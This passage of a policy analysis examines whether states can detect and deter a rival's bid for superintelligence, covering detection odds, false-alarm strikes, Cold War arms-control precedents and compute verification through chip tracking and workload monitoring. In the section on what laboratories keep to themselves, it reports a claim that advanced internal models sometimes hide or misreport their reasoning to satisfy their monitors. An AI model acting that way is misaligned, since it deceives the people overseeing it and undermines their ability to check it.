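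The danger of the technology itself also gives states a reason not to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works through an example in which winning is worth at most 1.5 and racing carries at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Cheating then makes sense only for a state that rates its chance of winning above 74 percent. The figure follows if keeping an agreement is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, since 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. But the threshold depends heavily on how much winning is worth, and it falls to 22 percent if winning is worth five times as much as the agreement.

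Chinese leaders may want this prize less than American strategists assume. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across many industries and are not aiming for AGI. If so, V is small for China, and even a mediocre watcher could deter it. But V could rise quickly if American companies showed that superintelligence was close.

The p in these formulas is the cheating state's own estimate of the chance that it will be detected. A secret satellite or a well-placed spy may improve the real odds of detection, but it won't deter a state that doesn't know about it. A government can advertise what it can see, but this also teaches its rival what to avoid.

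### A gigawatt campus and a hidden cluster

Since a response has to come before the project succeeds, detection is useful only if enough warning time remains. Let T be the number of months from the start of work until a response would come too late. Let R be the months that the watching state needs to confirm what it has found, decide what to do and act. It then has to detect the project by month T − R. If the chance of detection is the same every month, and detection takes M months on average, then

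p = 1 − e^(−(T − R) ÷ M)

and p is zero if T is no longer than R.

A gigawatt campus takes 18 to 30 months to build, and training takes three more months in this example. The hidden cluster has 100,000 H100e. In an existing building, installing the chips takes three months and training the model takes six, while a new building takes 24 months before training can start. The watching state needs three months to respond in every case. Analysts recognize the campus after six months on average and find the hidden cluster after three years, about as long as Iran's Fordow plant stayed secret. All of these numbers are illustrative. As before, C is 50 units, q is one half and V is 100 units.

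| Project | T (months) | M (months) | Found within ten years | Found in time (p) | p × C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, 18-month build | 21 | 6 | Over 99% | 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Campus, 30-month build | 33 | 6 | Over 99% | 99% | 49.7 | 0.3 |
| Hidden cluster, existing building | 9 | 36 | 96% | 15% | 7.7 | 42.3 |
| Hidden cluster, new building | 30 | 36 | 96% | 53% | 26.4 | 23.6 |

The threat easily deters a state from building either campus. It does not deter a state from putting a cluster in an existing building, even though the agency would find 96 percent of such clusters within ten years. A cluster in a new building is just as hard to find, but the owner has to hide it for 21 months longer, so it would expect to lose slightly by cheating.

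The agency would have to search much faster to make up for having so little time. To have a 50 percent chance of finding the cluster in an existing building in time, it would have to cut its average search from 36 months to less than nine. Cutting its response time to one month instead would raise that chance only from 15 to 20 percent.

The model's result for the campus depends on counting construction as part of the cheating. But American companies already have campuses of about a gigawatt. If one of them switched its campus to automated AI research, it wouldn't have to build anything, so a rival would get no warning from construction. To use those 18 to 30 months, the rival would have to object to the construction itself, before anyone could tell what the campus was for.

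### What a mistaken strike costs

If the watching state mistakes an ordinary cloud data center for a guilty project and attacks it, the attack may start the war that the state's threats were supposed to prevent.

Let b be the probability that a suspicious site is a real bid for superintelligence, H the harm if a real bid succeeds, and F the harm from a mistaken strike. Ignoring the risks of a justified strike, an attack looks worthwhile if

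b × H > (1 − b) × F, or b > F ÷ (F + H)

If the two harms are equal, the government should attack only when b is above 50 percent. If it thinks a rival's superintelligence would be ten times as bad as a mistaken strike, the threshold drops to 9 percent, and about ten of every eleven strikes made at that level of confidence would hit innocent sites. In the hypothetical search of 50,000 Chinese buildings, such a government would attack any building that passed the tests on both satellite images and power data, though that building would have only a 24 percent chance of hiding a cluster.

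A strike on a real project could also start a war, so governments should be more cautious than the formula implies. But the formula does show why fear is dangerous here, since the more a government dreads a rival's success, the weaker the evidence on which it will act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the warning from his earlier commentary that the two sides could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

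In AI Frontiers, Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that it is surging ahead, and activate their plans for sabotage. He also describes how, if each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, each could have a reason to attack first, even if it has no project worth attacking.

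Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence analysts judged that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear program. The analysts were right that Iraq was buying the tubes but wrong about their purpose. Similarly, a photograph of a data center doesn't show what its computers are being used for.

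Even a small risk of error adds up over time. If ten ambiguous projects appear each year and each has a 1 percent chance of provoking a mistaken strike, the chance of at least one such strike is about 10 percent over one year and 39 percent over five.

False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because a state has less reason to behave if its rival may attack it anyway. Let f be the chance that a state which keeps its word suffers the same response. Cheating then adds only p − f to its risk, and the condition for deterrence becomes

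(p − f) × C > G

For the hidden cluster in a new building, where deterrence barely held, an f of 10 percent is enough to make cheating pay.

### Watching for a red line

A threat to attack needs a red line, an act that would trigger the attack. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at the intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research. Critics object that nobody outside the laboratory could tell when a project had reached that point.

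Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centers are poor measures of progress on their own, since new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. He points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The officials had learned little from chips and buildings about what the company's researchers had worked out.

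Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of them about red lines. Nobody should be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and say clearly where it is. He doubts that a red line against recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research, meets these conditions. AI systems already help with this research, and each new model does a little more of it, so no single step would obviously justify an attack. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from a distance, and even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also keep improving a model after training.

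He also argues that the plan to use threats of sabotage as leverage for inspections is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. He proposes moving the red line to something visible, such as making advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centers. The watching state would then have the months of construction as warning, but the new red line would also forbid a lot of harmless computing.

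Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts AI development with a nuclear attack, in which the victim can see the missiles coming and knows who fired them. A country's gradual progress toward superintelligence gives no such clear signal. A rival might not notice a hidden project, and might misjudge a visible one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also reduce uncertainty about where the line is by talking to each other, and a small act of sabotage can signal that a project has gone too far. On visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most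 laboratories as remarkably lax, so well-equipped spies can learn a lot.

The comparison with cyberattacks works better against the objection about precise limits than against the objection about visibility. If hackers blacked out half the United States, the government would know and could respond afterward. But a state watching a possible recursion has to act before the harm occurs, on evidence that may be wrong.

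Rough knowledge may be enough for the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. A government that secretly corrupts training data at the wrong laboratory would waste an operation and might annoy a rival, but F is small, so it can act on modest evidence. However, such limited sabotage may achieve little. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. Missile strikes would do more damage, but only very strong evidence could justify them.

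### What laboratories keep to themselves

A November 2026 report on the American news site Axios gives some evidence of how much outsiders miss. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) wrote that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some people at the companies now want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

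The report strongly supports the critics on what buildings can reveal. Satellite images would show the same campus and cooling fans whichever model the company was running. A foreign analyst who judged American progress from public products would also have underestimated it, and will lose even that source if the companies stop releasing their best models. The analyst would then have to rely on occasional results. Mills mentions two: an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of others.

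Yet the same story also partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because it shows that American laboratories are leaking roughly the kind of knowledge MAIM depends on. If two dozen insiders will describe their employers' most sensitive work to a journalist, a foreign intelligence service with money and patience can probably learn much more.

That knowledge is still too vague to settle whether a rival has crossed a red line. A government can't tell from the phrase "far more powerful" whether a rival is three months or three years from superintelligence. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misreport it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the developers are unsure what their own models can do, a spy who copied every document would be unsure too. Her report also covers only two American companies, so it doesn't show that anyone could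 learn as much about a secret military project in China.

### Easy to see and easy to strike

Concentrating chips on large campuses makes them easier for a rival to watch, but also easier to attack. A government that fears attack therefore has a reason to spread its chips out or hide them, and each such step leaves its rival less sure of what that government is doing.

In the nuclear case, a country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait out a crisis because it can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Mazarr argues that this secure ability to strike back kept the peace during the Cold War. The other side could understand that attacking would be suicidal without knowing where each submarine was. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state must know where its rival's main projects are and be able to disable them, so hiding undermines the arrangement.

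Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to leave their projects exposed, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI sites in ways a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that a government that accepts MAIM could build data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could look inside. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, countries would also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction".

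Few governments would find it easy to let a rival inspect their laboratories by hacking, because the rival could use the same access to steal a model. Arnold notes that spying to check on progress is hard to distinguish from spying to get ahead.

Others would rather make AI sites able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the whole network of AI companies and infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr suggests that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own network, with active defenses and spare capacity. He also wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's programs, which would be much harder if China hid parts of its network too.

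Spare capacity does less harm than concealment. A country with twenty large campuses in the open can survive losing several, while satellites can still find and measure all twenty. American data centers already have some of this protection. Wrecking the five largest sites on Epoch AI's map would remove only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

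If that is right, MAIM's threat is weaker than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, although an attack on a single campus could still ruin the training run there. Concealment would weaken the threat further. An attacker that finds only one of ten equal hidden sites can destroy only a tenth of the project and has to guess about the rest.

Protecting AI projects against smaller attacks can create a new danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Governments could no longer use smaller attacks as early warnings, and a dispute could begin with an explosion instead of a corrupted data file.

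### What Washington and Beijing can each see

The two governments don't have the same view of each other.

| Evidence | Washington watching China | Beijing watching the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Good satellites, fewer public documents | Satellites, permits, published maps |
| Electricity | National totals by broad sector | Output of nearly every power plant |
| Chips | Records from friendly suppliers, but uncertain smuggling and Huawei output | Company filings, little access to suppliers |
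| Rented computing | Possible help from cloud companies | Little access to customer records |
| Models | Many published openly | Public products, with the strongest models held back |
| People | Laboratories close to a secretive state | Poorly secured private companies |

Arnold thinks China probably has the easier task for now. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, which gives Chinese intelligence a lot to follow, but the laboratories' security is weak. An American spy in China would have a harder job, because leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government and must help it when asked, and the state can watch its own citizens with few legal limits. American analysts do have one large advantage, because Chinese companies tend to publish their models, which anyone can download and test.

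If Arnold is right, the country that is behind has the better view, which may help keep the standoff stable. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a contest in which one country leads and the other is permanently behind. The weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI brings its benefits gradually, but it has a much stronger reason to attack if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. China, with about a seventh of America's compute, is closer to the weaker country's position, so it is useful that Chinese analysts can see American data centers well enough to avoid some false alarms.

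Seeing a rival's progress clearly does not always reassure the observer, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Armstrong and colleagues in which competitors who knew too much about each other's progress cut back on safety to keep up, making disaster more likely. Chinese officials who learned exactly how far ahead the American models were might rush their own projects or consider sabotage.

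China's leaders might also see everything and still not be alarmed. According to Delaney, influential figures in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power under an American monopoly on superintelligence. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat can fail even when the watching is good.

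### Short or long timelines

If superintelligence is only a year or two away, the compute for it will probably be in large data centers that both sides can already see. A state would have little time to hide its compute, since an underground gigawatt campus would take 4.5 to 12.5 years to build at the pace Hendrycks and colleagues estimate. If superintelligence takes longer, developers will also have more time to find ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. *Against racing to AGI* expects that advancing the frontier will eventually not require large data centers, and threatening them would then be of little use.

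Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether rapid progress toward AGI is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may assume the worst. Reaching AGI sooner could be safer if each side could observe the other's progress. Because false alarms add up over time, a one-year standoff gives governments fewer chances to make a fatal mistake than a ten-year one, which supports her argument.

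But she assumes governments can see one another's test results and the scale of their training. Mills's report suggests that the most important results increasingly stay inside the companies. Without that openness, governments could know as little about each other's progress in a fast race as in a slow one, and have less time to correct mistakes.

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, sees the speed of AI progress itself as the danger. He writes that companies under pressure already skimp on safety testing and security, and that fast changes in the economy, politics and military power will make international crises likely. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On that schedule, governments would have about a year left to agree on red lines, set up reliable hotlines or learn to interpret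 each other's projects. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to attack early if it believes it has time to respond, so predictions of short timelines could be destabilizing even if they proved wrong.

Both arguments are sound, but they partly rely on different meanings of "short timelines". The phrase can mean that dangerous AI arrives soon, or that the last stage of its development passes quickly. An early arrival helps the watcher because compute is still concentrated, but a quick last stage hurts the watcher because recursive self-improvement could begin in a data center that already exists.

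In the model, T is then the length of the recursion. If spies take six months on average to discover a recursion and a response takes three months, a recursion that lasts two years gives a 97 percent chance of catching it in time. At one year the chance is 78 percent, and at three months or less it is zero, however good the satellites are. Hendrycks and Khoja believe most projections put the recursion's length at months to years. Arnold and Abecassis take seriously the possibility that it would last only days or weeks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, which would leave plenty of time but no clear moment to act.

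A watcher therefore does best against a dangerous project that starts soon and takes years to finish, and worst against one that starts late, after developers have learned to work with small and scattered clusters, and finishes within weeks. States cannot choose how fast a recursion would run, but they can shorten R by agreeing beforehand on whom to call, what evidence to demand and which responses to try first. That would also give a government more time to discover that an alarm was false.

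## Moving from watching to inspection

Rivals that agree beforehand on whom to call and what evidence to demand are already cooperating a little, and they can go further before they admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972 but did not sign a treaty with extensive on-site inspections until 1987. In between, they checked on each other mainly with satellites, under rules that protected the satellites' view.

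### What satellites could count in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Under both, each country would check compliance with its own national technical means, would not interfere with the other's, and would not use deliberate concealment to impede them.

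Negotiators made this workable by limiting missile silos, which satellites could count. A silo was a deep concrete shaft with a heavy door, a fence and an access road. It took many months to dig and could not be moved, so American analysts could count about 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers in satellite images.

National intelligence could not show how many warheads each missile carried or how many spare missiles were in warehouses, and the Interim Agreement limited neither. The United States and the Soviet Union went on adding warheads to their missiles. A freeze on AI data centers would have a similar gap, because newer chips and better training methods can make a site far more capable while its buildings stay the same.

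The ban on concealment also caused arguments. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over their silos during construction. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but later made them smaller.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many of these missiles traveled on trucks and could be hidden in a large garage, so satellites were not enough. Each country handed over a list of its missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the list and could then return at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. They also watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, because it made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one.

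The INF Treaty kept the 1972 rules on satellites and added a new one. Up to six times a year, each country could ask the other to open the roofs of the shelters at certain missile bases and display the missiles. The other country had six hours to comply.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, so that they could not help run a nationwide missile defense. This one was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

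Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation in early 1984. Members of Congress toured the site in 1987, but the two governments went on disputing its purpose. Washington then refused to conclude another treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar violated the ABM Treaty.

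Six years passed between the detection of the Soviet radar and the Soviet Union's admission of the violation, even though the radar had a fixed location, an unusual shape and a treaty clause that covered its type. The delay did little harm because the Soviet Union never finished the radar. In the same time, a hidden AI cluster could complete about a dozen six-month training runs. Its owner could also offer a more plausible innocent explanation, that the cluster was serving customers.

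### What replaced inspections after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it provided for short-notice inspections of nuclear bases and regular exchanges of data, and it barred each country from interfering with the other's national technical means. The inspections mattered most for warheads, because someone has to be at the base to check how many are under a missile's nose cone.

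Inspections under New START had stopped long before the treaty ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the United States and Russia made 18 visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic and that Vladimir Putin halted access in 2023. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) explains that Donald Trump did not take up the offer and wants talks that include China. Russia then said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf's *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* (2026).

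The United States now has to rely mainly on satellites and its other technical means, which give it less confidence than inspections did, according to *After New START* (2026). New START's ban on interfering with those means has also lapsed. The Federation of American Scientists adds that budget cuts at the State Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have reduced the government's capacity to carry out a new agreement. Inspections can therefore end and leave a country dependent on its own intelligence again, so it may regret letting that intelligence decline while inspectors are at work.

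### Eight steps for AI compute

Rivals could adopt the steps below one at a time. The table runs from the least to the most intrusive.

| Step | Blind spot it would close | What it exposes | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with satellites | Gaps in images caused by lasers or jamming | Almost nothing new | At once |
| No concealment of cooling and power | Sites disguised as factories or warehouses | Rough capacity of each site | At once for new sites |
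| Lists of large sites | Sites the rival has missed | Locations, including military ones | Within months |
| Notice of new construction | Late discovery, unclear purpose | Investment plans | Within months |
| Chip registries | Chips with no known owner | Purchases and total compute | One to two years for most chips |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that move after registration | Rough location, and perhaps an opening for hackers | Now for some Nvidia chips, years for a version that resists states |
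| Visits | Number and type of chips under a roof | Layout, suppliers and security | At once, with permission |
| Monitoring of workloads | What the chips are doing | Models, code and customer data, unless the design protects them | One to five years |

The first five need little new technology, so their timing depends mostly on politics. Visits are more intrusive than location reports but easier to start, because an inspector can count chips without any new hardware.

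A ban on concealment would need clearer wording than the one in SALT I, which covered only deliberate measures. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, and many operators smooth their power use to protect the grid. These companies could truthfully say that they were not trying to hide anything. Governments could agree that outdoor coolers and substations at any site above 10 megawatts must stay uncovered, and that operators who smooth their load must share their unsmoothed power readings.

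Once a government has declared a list of all its large sites, any other large cluster is a violation whatever its purpose, and the two sides need not argue over what it was computing. Without a list, an unknown data center is just a building that analysts hadn't noticed. The list would also give a rival a set of targets, which matters to a government under the threat of MAIM, though the rival can already find most of the largest sites.

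Notice of construction would warn a rival of a new campus a full building period in advance, but it would give no warning of existing campuses.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends building a monitoring system around chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers, since even a dispersed project depends on the same narrow supply chain. Monitors would first locate chips through declarations and inspections, or by watching the factories, and then track them. A monitor at the gate of a chip packaging plant would do much the same work as the inspectors at Votkinsk.

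A registry that recorded only new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, then after one year the chips sold since the registry opened would make up about 60 percent of all computing power ever sold, and after two years 84 percent. But older chips would remain outside the registry, including those already smuggled.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, a number that satellite images leave uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors could open a random sample of servers. If 1 percent of the servers contained such chips, opening 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Scher and Thiergart also propose installing cameras to make sure that declared chips stay on site.

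### Chips that report their location

A chip can show where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers. For a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds, a time its owner could lengthen but not shorten.

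The method fails if someone steals the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine near the server could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the method's precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

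Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool tracks the location of chips using signal delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Voltgrid News notes that the company has given no start date for the requirement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the US Commerce Department uses the tool's records in audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Most of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold are therefore still not covered.

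Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package.

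Companies could satisfy the act with facility inspections, written statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking.

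Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against putting tracking features in its chips and against "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia has made a similar argument against remote "kill switches", which it says would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). A location report is less dangerous than a switch that disables the chip, but a buyer in Beijing cannot easily confirm that a location-reporting feature does not include such a switch.

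The American scheme is also one-sided, because Washington would learn where exported chips are without Beijing learning anything about chips in the United States. One of the other bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would push Chinese companies further toward Huawei's chips, which do not report to Washington. A reciprocal system would need both countries' chips to carry a device that both governments had examined. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this device could be a second processor beside the chip, which would at least avoid redesigning the chip.

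### Checking what the chips do

Monitoring workloads is the only step that directly addresses the question satellites cannot answer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design from June 2026 that engineers could add to existing data centers. It avoids the need for a chip that both countries trust:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes through the network.
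2. A simple, closely examined device computes a digital fingerprint of each record, so that the operator can't alter the record later without detection.
3. The verifying country picks records at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection repeat the declared work and compare the results with the records.
5. A filter limits what information leaves the room, so that the verifier learns whether the results match without taking away the model.

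Because the checks are random, the verifier has to repeat only a small part of the work, just as inspectors have to open only some of the servers. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, tapping a data center's connection to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. For Horinger, that would be under $640,000. Tapping the much heavier traffic between chips inside the building is harder, and Cankaya expects operators would have to introduce it in phases.

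A cruder method would restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could still serve a chatbot, because text takes up little space, but it would struggle to exchange training updates with other groups. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, is a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send over a link of 10 megabytes a second.

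Compression weakens this limit. If the developers of a secret run could compress their updates as heavily as Covenant-72B's developers did, each exchange would take about 46 minutes, and they would need one only about every 30 steps. The limit would still slow the run a great deal, and inspectors could confirm it without seeing any code.

### How long the tools would take

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data center computing today but could within a few years of serious effort (five, in their summary). They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including training that splits across many sites with almost no loss, rapid progress in algorithms, and secret military uses that the rules must still cover. Their scheme needs special hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center, checked by both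 sides, where sensitive comparisons can run in private.

Scher and Thiergart similarly think that inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in, but that most of the technical methods need years of research. They single out a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

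*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could eventually provide evidence of compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. The three layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until research has advanced considerably. The paper gives no date for the move to inspection.

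*AI 2040*, the scenario in which Washington and Beijing agree to slow down, is the most optimistic, with verification technology taking one to two years to develop, according to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The plan also assumes that it would take about ten years before anyone could build computing capacity that governments cannot track. The AI Futures Project supposes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. If verification technology took five years to develop, starting now, it would not be ready until the end of 2031, and states would have to get through the most dangerous period with satellites, spies and whatever visits they could arrange.

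The studies mostly give intelligence a supporting role. Harack and colleagues find it useful for learning the broad outline of a rival's program, such as its investment in compute and power, but of limited use for learning what the computers do. Baker and colleagues count intelligence agencies as a full layer of verification because the agencies can work without permission, but list satellite images only among the weaker supplements. They add that outsiders would have trouble checking an agency's findings, which matters if one government has to persuade others that a violation occurred.

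Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to halt superintelligence gives intelligence agencies the most to do at the start. The agencies would work with police and regulators to locate existing chips, and inspectors would then monitor those chips inside approved facilities.

### Whether a stopgap delays the real thing

If watching from outside works tolerably well, governments may see little reason to accept inspectors. Nuclear testing is a discouraging example. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Underground testing continued for decades, and a 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force.

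The United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent this in SALT I by giving the Interim Agreement a five-year limit and committing themselves to keep negotiating. When it expired in October 1977 with no successor ready, both governments announced that they would keep observing it.

Better tools would not remove the political obstacles either. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the United States and China would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who gets the benefits. Washington might find a deal that let China catch up unacceptable, while Beijing would see one that preserved a large American lead as containment. This objection applies less to the early steps in the table, since two governments can promise not to blind each other's satellites without deciding who should be ahead.

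Intelligence also gives inspectors something to check declarations against. Suppose that a government leaves a tenth of its large sites off its list, and that its rival has independently found 30 of its sites. If the omissions are random, the chance that at least one of the 30 is missing from the list is

1 − 0.9^30 = 96 percent

When agencies find a site missing from a country's declaration, inspectors know where to request a visit. In 1993, American satellite photographs supported a demand to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused. The agencies also have to start early, because images of a building's foundations or a delivery of chips are hard to replace once the roof is on. IFP would therefore pair the agencies' own monitoring with verification research, test hardware and a fully verifiable data center.

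In practice, a government that wanted to cheat would leave out the sites it thought its rival had missed, and the more it knew about the rival's intelligence, the better it could choose them. An agency preparing for inspections therefore has reason to keep some of its discoveries secret, even though secrecy weakens deterrence.
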